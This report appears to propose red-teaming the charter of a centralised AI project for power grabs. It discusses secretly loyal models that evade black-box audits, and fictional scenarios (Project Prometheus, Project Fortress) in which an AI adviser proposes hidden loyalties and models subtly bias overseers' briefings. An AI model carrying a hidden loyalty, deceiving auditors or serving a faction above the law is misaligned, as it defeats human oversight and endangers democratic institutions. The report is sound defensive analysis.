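# Testing a single national or international AI project for power grabs before it is launched

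## What a single AI project is, and what it means to red-team one

A centralised AI project is a single organisation, run or overseen by one or more governments, that does all or most of the frontier AI development in its territory. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day. A fairly small number of competing companies now build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Some official advisers, researchers and commentators want to replace that competition with a single project, usually because they think it would be safer or would win a race against a rival country. Others think it would give too much power to too few people.

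A power grab means taking control of a state or other institution by getting round the legal and political checks on it. A power red team would be a group that studies the plan for a centralised AI project before it starts and tries to work out how a leader, a faction, a company or a member state might use the project for a power grab. Nobody is known to have run such a team.

In this report, the charter is the law, treaty, contract or order that sets up the project and determines who decides what. Launch is when the charter takes effect and the project receives computing power, staff and models.

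### Three forms

In a government-run project, the state owns the organisation and a minister, general or president heads it. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. It was less purely governmental than people tend to remember. The Army was in charge, but the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The charter of a government-run AI project would probably be a statute or an executive order.

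In a public-private consortium, the companies continue to exist. They pool chips, staff and models under an agreement with the government, which influences the project through contract terms, board seats or a veto over certain decisions. The charter is then likely to be a set of contracts, some of them confidential, so an outsider may struggle to read it as a whole.

Several states can also set up a project together by treaty. The familiar precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose council gives each member state one vote. An AI project's data centres would have to be in some country, and that country's police and army could enter them whatever the voting rules were. This problem matters much less for particle physics.

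These forms mix easily. A treaty organisation could hire an American company to do all its training, and a government-run project could depend entirely on two cloud providers. So the name on the door is a poor guide, and a red team would do better to ask who has the last word over the machines, the staff and the model weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever holds them can run it.)

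### Attacking a plan before it starts

A red team is a group told to defeat a plan or system in order to find its weaknesses before a real opponent does. The practice comes from war games. Prussian officers in the nineteenth century moved red and blue blocks across maps, and in American games of the Cold War the blue side played the United States while the red side played the Soviet Union and tried to win. Intelligence agencies adopted the idea to challenge their own settled opinions. Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, set up a small unit called the Red Cell to write deliberately contrary analysis. In an office building, an auditor might check that every door has a lock, while a red team might put on delivery uniforms, carry a heavy box to the entrance and wait for a polite employee to hold the door.

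A document can be red-teamed in the same way. Suppose a draft charter lets the director declare an emergency and, while it lasts, suspend the rules on who may use the strongest models. (This clause is invented, but similar emergency powers are fairly common.) A lawyer checking the draft for consistency might well approve it, but someone playing an ambitious director would declare an emergency in the first week and never end it. The drafters could easily fix this at that stage by letting only a court or legislature declare an emergency, and by having the declaration lapse after two weeks unless that body renews it.

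Before launch, a red team can test the project's charter, appointments, dismissal powers, contracts and access rules. Appointments and dismissal powers matter as much as the charter. For example, a board with well-drafted rules is still weak if five of its members are friends of the president. The contracts with companies that hand over chips and models cover what those companies keep and what they get back if the project closes. Access rules determine who may use the most capable systems, for which purposes, and who reads the logs afterwards. A red team would want to examine all of these together, because a safeguard in one can depend on a person or a clause in another.

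There are two reasons to red-team the project before launch. First, the plan can still change. A legislature can withhold the money, a state can refuse to sign, and a company can decline to hand over its model weights until a clause is rewritten. Second, nobody holds the project's power yet. After launch, the people whose conduct a red team would question may control both the most capable AI in the country and the red team's access to the project's facilities.

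A red team working before launch attacks a description of the project, and some weaknesses will only appear once people have worked under the rules for a while. Outsiders may also never see the description. Harry Truman became vice-president in January 1945 but learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after Franklin Roosevelt's death had made him president. A government that modelled an AI project closely on the Manhattan Project might launch it before most legislators knew that a charter existed.

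### Where things stand in December 2026

The best-known official call for a single American project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 annual report, as quoted in the online military affairs magazine War on the Rocks, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to obtain advanced AI. In February 2025, the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, described the contest over AI as "Manhattan Project 2". Wright's phrase was a slogan, and neither it nor the commission's recommendation created an organisation.

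Later that year President Donald Trump made the same comparison when he created the Genesis Mission. His order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The resemblance is limited. The order directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform that combines its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific datasets. Researchers use the platform to train models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Companies take part through research partnerships, but the order doesn't merge them or put the Energy Department in charge of their frontier models.

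The first awards also spread the work across many organisations, rather than giving most of it to one. According to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. A power red team might still question why the order requires the Energy Secretary to report on the mission every year to the president, through two senior White House officials, but contains no matching duty to report to Congress.

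The government has gone further on access to the companies' own models. In an order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government also helps to choose the partners who get early access. Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

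Officials and leading companies agreed the details of the framework at the White House in early August, but the administration did not publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the terms, based on sources and other reports. The government would hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access to them in detail, with limits even on what the developer's own employees could do. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to red-team the charter of a future centralised project, since outsiders could not read even the text of this much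 smaller framework.

How voluntary such a scheme is depends partly on what happens to companies that refuse government requests. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho describe what followed in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Secretary announced that he was having the company labelled a risk to the national-security supply chain. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of its models, then lifted them after 18 days. One court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another that still lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its systems. So a government can already put heavy pressure on a frontier developer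 without any charter, and the courts have partly limited that pressure.

Public ownership of AI companies has moved from the fringe to ordinary political discussion within a year. In June 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump was planning to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half, though no legal mechanism existed for either. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five per cent stake in the leading companies. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (Hill and Menke) put that stake at about $800 billion across six companies and criticised it as far too small to pay for what the country needs.

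Most of this argument is about money, and owning shares does not necessarily bring control. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government took no board seat when it bought about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and that Trump told *TIME* "I might" about doing the same with the two AI companies. But if one owner held half of every large developer, and the shares carried votes, that owner would have very strong influence over all the competitors at once, and merging them would be much easier.

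A few people want full nationalisation. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, for instance, argued in October that AI is too dangerous to stay in the hands of oligarchs (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). But nationalisation would not by itself produce a centralised project, since a state can own several laboratories and keep them competing.

Abroad, governments are discussing common rules. In September Finland was leading a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Britain had not signed it when Wingate (2026) reported on it in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The same month Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the United Nations Britain's help in drawing up "a single set of global principles and standards". Hours earlier Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's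 *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

Burnham set out his most recent proposal on 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the G20 summit of 27–28 November 2027 as the target. His proposal assumes that there will still be separate developers and that somebody will inspect them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same assumptions that day when he called for audits, mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block training runs or releases, according to an Axios account reposted by Ya Libnan.

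The Super Intelligence Force is the body that sounds most like a single project. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is a task force to coordinate federal policy, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it will not work as a research laboratory. Its report is due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Civil liberties are among the subjects, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That is probably the closest any of these efforts comes to reviewing how AI could help someone abuse power. But the report goes to the president and his chief of staff, and a power red team would have to count both among the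 people who might misuse a national project.

As far as public reporting shows, no government had announced a centralised project by 5 December 2026, and none had ordered a review of how one could serve a power grab. Neither secret work nor a project assembled in stages would show up in that reporting. The American government already has early access to models, has put pressure on one developer, and is discussing equity stakes. It could add to these one agreement at a time until it controlled most frontier development, without ever issuing a charter. A red team that waited for a launch date could therefore start too late. It would have to start from the first agreement that moved computing power, staff or model weights under government control.

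## How a few people could take or abuse power through the project

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could pass a resolution demanding that he lift it. The troops' helicopters needed permission to fly over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve the flight, could not get a clear answer about its purpose and refused three times. The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late, and by 01:02 enough lawmakers had reached the building to pass the resolution.

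Kim was one of several people who held back that night, and Won (2025) describes others in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. All seven members of a military counterintelligence command's legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. Yoon personally telephoned the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service to order help with arrests, but the deputy head did not comply.

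After President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, the generals tried to carry out most of the illegal orders, but field commanders hesitated, according to Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*. Lawmakers and ordinary citizens barricaded the entrances to the National Assembly. The national police chief sent officers there but would not arrest lawmakers, and a court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison. The same court sentenced Yoon to life for leading an insurrection, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. A ruling on Yoon's appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

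A ruler who wants to break the law has always needed many helpers, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. The grant-maker Longview Philanthropy calls this "coalition substitution" in its 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*. A power red team would probably start by listing the people whose cooperation a power grab needs today and working out which of them the project's models would replace.

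A coup may need fewer people than one would expect. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so each tries to join whichever side the others seem to be joining. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement can come true. A tenth of an army can take over this way while the rest looks on.

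Davidson thinks the same could happen with machines. A coup might succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI secretly served the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. So "when in doubt, do nothing" is not a safe rule for automated forces. An airspace control system with that rule might have stopped Yoon's helicopters by withholding approval, but drones with the same rule would have stood by while a smaller force cleared the chamber.

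### Singular loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors: AI that is loyal only to leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced AI. The paper assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking, weapons design and similar work, which was far beyond the systems of April 2025.

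An AI system has a singular loyalty when it obeys one person or small group above the law and every other duty. This can happen openly, without anyone plotting it. For example, an institution might automate jobs to save money or because a rival is doing so. Someone then has to specify whose instructions the new systems follow. The head of the institution has real authority and reasonably asks that they follow his instructions.

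In Forethought's military example, a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. In another example, a company builds an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction, and management rejects wider ethical limits because they would slow the work down. The AI might therefore follow an instruction to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, since doing so may not break any law.

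Centralisation probably makes singular loyalty worse too, although Forethought does not list it among the effects. At the moment a defence ministry can buy from several developers, who train their models to different rules. A developer can also refuse a use it objects to, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A centralised project might well write one set of rules for the models used in the army, the ministries and its own laboratories. If the president appoints the person who approves those rules, choosing one ally affects all of those models.

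A rule in the charter that models must follow the law would help, but people often disagree about what the law requires when it matters. South Korea's constitution, for example, gives the president the power to declare martial law. Yoon also had an aide draft press guidance that defended his decree with false claims. A lower court acquitted him on that charge, ruling that presidential secretaries were not legally exempt from carrying out such an instruction. The Seoul High Court disagreed in April 2026 and held that officials need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. An AI in the aide's position would have had to decide immediately whether the law required it to comply, and courts still disagreed about that more than a year later.

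South Korea has also not settled when its soldiers may refuse orders. The law requires them to obey official orders from their superiors. In June 2026 the defence ministry was still reviewing a right to object to doubtful orders and, in some cases, to refuse them, as Hwang reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026). Opposition lawmakers worry that soldiers would abuse such a right and disrupt the chain of command. Anyone drafting the equivalent rule for military AI would face the same disagreement. Longview Philanthropy treats whether a model should refuse an order that looks valid, if the model predicts that a court would later strike the order down, as an open research problem.

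Automation doesn't have to weaken the check. A model that reliably refused clearly illegal orders would have been a stronger check than most of Yoon's generals were. The red team would need to find out whether the charter would produce that kind of model, and who could change the model's rules afterwards.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a singular loyalty that someone has built into an AI system and hidden from the people who test and use it. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a senior executive of the AI project. The executive first replaces human researchers with AI workers that openly obey him. He then has them make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually one of these successors passes its security tests, and the army and the ministries adopt it. No other human needs to know about the plan. Without the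 AI workers, people would have to do a large amount of technical work, and some of them would probably notice what it was for.

*AI Integrity* (2026) also includes people lower down the organisation among those who could abuse power. Junior engineers work directly on the training process and attract less attention than executives. Other employees with legitimate access may be working for a foreign intelligence service or have a grievance. This matters for a red team because a rule that covers only the director would miss most of the people with direct access to the models.

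*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built to have secret loyalties, in three sizes. Auditors who could only question the models missed the loyalty most of the time even when they knew whom the models served, though knowing this helped. This is less reassuring than the evidence in 2025, when Forethought wrote that the deception that researchers had trained into AI systems was basic and easy to discover. Checks on the training data reliably found the planted examples, so a charter that kept auditors away from that data would rule out the check that worked best.

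According to Forethought, centralisation makes a secret loyalty harder to find and more damaging. When several developers have similar capabilities, a government can use one developer's models to monitor another's. If a single project is far ahead, only its own staff and models understand the latest ways of hiding a loyalty, and the models used for checking may be compromised too. The army and the ministries also depend on a single supplier, so one hidden flaw affects all of them.

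### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means a few people have sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's. It is dangerous even if the army and the ministries have not adopted AI.

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the most capable AI. Rising costs and faster AI-driven research could leave fewer developers at the frontier. Within each developer, restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities would apply to ordinary staff, but perhaps not to a chief executive who wants unmonitored use to be more productive, or to a head of state who cites national security. Once AI does the research, the project can also dismiss the researchers who used to need the best models. The few people who still have access might be able to hide how capable those models are.

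How they could use them depends on who they are. A group with a large enough lead in hacking could take over other people's military systems, or it could use AI to develop and build its own weapons in secret. A head of state might not need to do either. In one of Forethought's scenarios, he puts all frontier AI development under a new agency on national security grounds and keeps the best strategic and legal advice for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages, and he brings selective lawsuits against his opponents. He then has his AI stage a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody is able to resist.

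A centralised project creates nearly exclusive access to frontier models from the day it launches, because hardly anyone else in the country is building them. It also has no competitors, so it has less commercial reason to release its best work. Supporters often argue that such a project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and rival states, but the same argument supports limiting access to a few users. A red team should expect most clauses that restrict access to come with a good safety argument, which will often be right. It would still need to check that each clause leaves more than one independent body with access.

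The risk factors also reinforce one another. Forethought illustrates this with Project Prometheus, a fictional project that the US government launches in 2030 and puts under Dr Nathan Reeves, with very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and his private AI adviser proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty because the project is so far ahead of them. The army adopts the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

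The uneventful beginning of this story is the part that is useful to a red team. Whoever appointed Reeves gave him too much authority. Apparently no rule required him to keep human researchers, and nobody else could use the adviser or read what it told him. A charter could address all of these problems, but it is probably too late for one to help once the army depends on his systems.

### Routes that need no coup

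Taxes give a government a practical reason to care about its citizens, because healthy, employed people pay more. States that rely on oil or mineral revenue often become less accountable, and Forethought and Longview Philanthropy worry that AI revenue could have the same effect. A centralised project would also weaken the legislature's threat to withhold money, because if the project brought in most of the state's income, closing it would mean closing schools and hospitals too.

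*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, combines this with control over information in an invented scenario called Project Fortress. In 2029 a company named Apex AI automates AI research, and competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The American government responds by putting all the country's AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

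By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the merged company control of 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and Chinese dominance if he blocks it, so he drops the proposal. The models run on Apex's architecture and are biased towards Apex, but too subtly for less advanced models to detect. Most citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, and these are usually Apex or Paradox products too. By 2035 the executives could take over the council outright, but they do not need to.

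In the scenario, Apex never holds a majority of seats on the council, so a red team that only counted votes would have missed the problem. It could have found the problem before the first meeting by asking who supplied the council's briefings. 80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised, and it tells us little about how likely such an outcome is. But regulators often do depend on the companies they regulate for technical information, and here the companies would also supply the tools for checking it.

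Other abuses fall well short of permanent rule. Governments and businesses already collect more data than they can analyse, and Longview Philanthropy warns that AI could make it cheap to monitor any political opponent, from protesters to judges. It thinks near-universal surveillance may already be possible in rich countries. Forethought adds that governments lack the staff to use many of their legal powers fully. With enough AI labour, officials could enforce every minor tax and planning rule against the opposition and leave their friends alone. If most of the country used the project's models, officials might also be tempted to look through the record of what people had asked the models.

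The people in charge could also hand out access as a favour. A ministry, company or political party with early use of a much better model would have an advantage over its competitors, and the managers who granted access could expect something in return. In Project Fortress, only people with direct connections to the council or the big AI companies have the most advanced tools. Governments have long traded import licences and building permits for favours, but a few months' lead in AI could be worth far more.

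*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that power can also concentrate between countries. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe how an actor that controls AI infrastructure that others depend on could use it to dictate terms. A government might threaten to switch off another country's hospital scheduling or air defences unless that country signed a trade deal. In a project set up by treaty, the host state could do this to its partners. Domestic checks may not help much, because a legislature and its voters might support putting pressure on foreigners.

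### A test sheet

The table below gives one way to test a particular charter against the routes described in these accounts, none of which explains how to do so. Its checks mostly follow proposals by Forethought and Longview Philanthropy, while the evidence and failure conditions are worked out from the routes.

The sheet needs a column for evidence because a check can exist on paper and still fail. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored the National Assembly's resolution to lift martial law, as ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* recalls. In 2024 the Assembly used the same power and it worked, largely because citizens, soldiers, police and officials behaved differently. Reading the constitution would not have revealed that difference, so wherever possible the red team should watch someone try to get past the check.

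| Route | Who could do it | What they would need | Check that should stop them | Evidence that the check works | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models openly loyal to a leader | Head of state, minister or project director | Power to set or change the models' rules | Models put the law above any person's orders, and rule changes need several independent approvals | The written rules, plus a trial in which the director gives a clearly illegal order and then tries to change the rules alone | The model obeys, or one office can rewrite the rules |
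| Models secretly loyal to someone | Executive, engineer or foreign agent on the staff | A way to alter training data, code or weights without review | Several people review every change, and outside auditors see the data and code | A blind trial in which a separate team plants a harmless hidden preference in a test model | The auditors miss it, or the project can refuse them the data |
| Exclusive access | Head of state, security officials or executives | Unlogged use, or a private share of computing power | Several independent bodies can use the best models and read the logs | A drill in which the director requests unlogged use and a legislative committee requests ordinary use | The director succeeds, or the committee does not |
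| Public revenue depends on the project | Governing party or project managers | Income that reaches the government without a regular vote | The legislature controls the income and can afford to suspend the project | A budget forecast with the project closed for a year | The state could not pay for essential services |
| Control of what overseers know | A supplier, or the project's own staff | Overseers who rely on the project's models and data | Overseers have their own experts, data and AI tools | A trial review of an important decision without the project's help | The overseers cannot complete it, or the project chooses what they see |
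| Surveillance and selective enforcement | Governing party, police or intelligence services | Bulk personal data and permission to search it for named people | A court approves each target, and outsiders review the searches | A trial run whose search log a judge's staff can match to warrants | A search has no warrant, or the log has gaps |
| Favoured access | Ministers, managers or member states | Discretion over who gets a model, and when | Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal | Two trial applications that differ only in the applicant's political ties | The answers differ without a recorded reason |
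| Coercion of other countries | The government in charge, or the host state | Power to cut off AI services on which others depend | Affected states have a vote and a notice period, and can run essential services elsewhere | A rehearsal in which the host withdraws service | Partners lose essential services before they can appeal |

Some of these trials need working systems, which the project will not have before launch. The red team could use the founding companies' existing models, which would at least let it test whether the staff follow the procedures. Where no trial is possible, the red team should probably record a failure until someone supplies the evidence. Otherwise the drafters could pass by leaving all the difficult parts for later.

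Other failures cannot be fixed by better wording. If the project absorbs every frontier developer in the country, its overseers cannot get an equally good model from another domestic developer. They could use an older or foreign model, but in Project Fortress the less advanced models miss the bias. The drafters would have to either leave a second developer outside the project or openly accept the weakness.

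Fixing one weakness can also make a different kind of power grab easier. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. If a plan failed the test for secret loyalties and the drafters responded by letting the interior minister inspect all the training data, they would need to repeat the tests in the rows on surveillance and open loyalty to check whether the minister could take or abuse power.

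### Doubts about the threat model

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe. It adds, reasonably, that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Stories like Project Prometheus do this only partly, because the writer can decide that every audit fails. A test on a real charter would be more informative, because the people defending each check would try to make it work.

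Another doubt is about how fast AI will progress and spread. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI may be less powerful than it fears, or that automated research may not speed up very much. Competitors could then catch up, and regulators would have time to adapt. Slow progress would weaken the argument about coups, since all three of Forethought's risk factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out. It would have less effect on the argument about surveillance, selective enforcement and favoured access, which can do harm with much more modest systems.

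Shared progress among AI developers offers less protection against a power grab when development is centralised. Under competition, the leading developer has to pull ahead of its rivals and stay there, whereas a centralised project gains a domestic lead by absorbing or closing its rivals, however slowly the technology improves. Foreign developers might still be close behind. That would make it harder to coerce other countries, but it would give a domestic opposition little protection unless it could use the foreign models.

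Coups have become less common and almost never happen in established democracies, though Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones worldwide between 1950 and 2010. In his AXRP interview, Davidson agrees that established democracies resist military coups well. He is less confident about executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time, and he cites Venezuela and Hungary. He also argues that resistance to coups depends partly on the soldiers. American troops are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, but robots that replaced them would have whatever loyalties somebody gave them. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current American law to have those robots simply follow the president.

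Both sides can use the South Korean case. Yoon failed within hours, and the court that convicted him thought his plan was not very sophisticated. According to Just Security, the court also observed that presidents in advanced democracies rarely turn the army on the legislature, because those countries have better ways of defusing conflicts early. A sceptic can therefore say that a clumsy attempt in a country with weak safeguards proves little about countries with stronger ones. But Asia News Network argues that the attempt would probably have succeeded if the helicopters had arrived on time and the troops had crossed the bridge. It seems that a few refusals can matter a great deal, though it is harder to tell from one case how often they do.

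80,000 Hours suggests that would-be rulers may also hesitate to stage a coup with AI if they doubt it will do what they want, because it might turn on them. That is probably true of AI that misbehaves visibly. But Forethought argues that AI with well-hidden aims would look trustworthy. Plotters might go ahead, succeed for a while and then lose control to the AI.

A power red team might help the people it is worried about. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas or set off a scramble to move first. It also thinks power-seekers could misuse detailed threat-modelling more easily than work on audits or transparency, and a power red team does a lot of detailed threat-modelling. The team could publish which checks failed and withhold how it got past them. But if the government received the full version, those details would go to some of the people the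 test sheet treats as suspects.

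## The view that a good charter can make one project safe

Some people who worry about power grabs think a centralised project could be worth having if its charter were good enough. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, tentatively favours one run by a coalition of democracies, although he counts the concentration of power among his main doubts. On this view, a power red team tests the design of the draft charter by finding holes in it. The drafters close them, and the red team attacks the new draft.

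### The case for a monopoly

MacAskill makes his case in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He thinks AI might improve so quickly around that point that its developers would badly need to slow down, and that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. A project with no close rivals could stop, check its models and start again, which would be hard for a company whose rivals were a few weeks behind.

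AI companies publish thresholds at which they promise to pause or add safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A centralised project could choose one set of thresholds without worrying that a domestic competitor would ignore them.

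Guarding the model weights might be easier too. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a single project to have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and closer government protection. But they also expect it to attract more serious attacks, so they are unsure whether theft would become less likely.

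Finally, a monopoly could restrict dangerous uses. Today, a customer refused by one developer can try another, but a ban by the only developer would apply to everyone it supplied. However, that developer could also permit a harmful use for all its customers.

The argument for pausing also depends on foreign developers being some way behind. Hadshar and Davidson warn that China might respond to an American project by speeding up, which could use up the time the monopoly was supposed to provide.

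### Governments that check each other

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar consider what would happen if the project succeeded completely. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI improved fast enough, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm everyone else. Its board would in practice be a world government, even if nobody had intended to create one.

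They think this possibility makes a government project more attractive than a private one. Company boards were never meant to govern countries, and a chief executive with an AGI might outwit or ignore the board. The government would probably step in before that happened, and would then have to set up a public project in a hurry. They also prefer several governments to one, because if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. They hold these conclusions weakly and do not claim to have weighed everything that matters.

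MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition to build in checks. First, each member would fear the others. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. To illustrate the second reason with invented numbers, suppose one democratic leader in ten would abuse the project if able to. A project run by one country then has a one in ten chance of having such a leader in charge. If nine countries have equal votes and their leaders' characters are unrelated, the chance that at least five of the leaders would abuse the project is less than one in a thousand.

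Real coalitions would do worse than this. The same political mood can bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once. *AGI and World Government* cites a survey in which 31 per cent of people in the likeliest member countries thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be good. That is well below the 64 per cent across all 24 countries surveyed, but still a large share. Members are also unlikely to have equal votes. MacAskill's own draft treaty gives the United States 52 per cent of the vote, so the chance would return to one in ten on any decision that needed only a simple majority. The calculation also leaves out the host country's physical control of the data centres.

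MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's voting weight fixed in advance so that no member can gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. They recognise that fixed weights could become very unfair over time, so they propose an interim arrangement that the members must renegotiate after some years. A red team would ask what happens if the members can't agree. If the old terms simply continue, the country that benefits most from them has a strong incentive to let the talks fail. The drafters could instead require a freeze on new training until there is a deal, which would at least give that country something to lose.

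### Testing the seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design for a project run by the US government. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features: channels for raising alarms, pause protocols, a powerful board, auditors and risk monitors, a division for intelligence and crisis planning, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for research done by AI. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise development.

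The board matters most, because several of the other features depend on it. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or forbid large training runs and certain uses of new models inside the project. At several checkpoints, including before the project used a model for its own research, technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the model was safe. This would be a good defence against someone like Dr Reeves, the fictional director who replaced his researchers with AI loyal to him, because he would have to convince experts who did not work for him that each new model was safe.

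A president would have a much easier time. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's appointments on those of two nuclear safety bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The president nominates the members of both and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three members of the first may come from one party. When she wrote in September 2025, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent still let Congress protect members of some such bodies from dismissal without good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection, holding that the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf. The NRC has lost its independence as a result, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026). Trump had fired one of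 its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before the ruling.

The court left room for protecting officials who exercise no executive power, so Congress might be able to protect a purely advisory board from dismissal, but a president could ignore its advice. A board that can stop a training run almost certainly exercises executive power, so a president could sack it. The Federal Reserve has kept its independence because of the history of central banks in the early United States, according to The Regulatory Review, but an AI board has no such history.

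A design test could still improve the board. Suppose the red team, playing the president, dismisses three members and appoints friends as temporary replacements. The drafters might respond with a rule that no model can pass a checkpoint until a full board of Senate-confirmed members has voted. A president who dismissed members would then halt his own project until the Senate confirmed replacements. A court might object to the rule, and a friendly Senate might confirm anyone, but taking over the board would at least be slower and more public.

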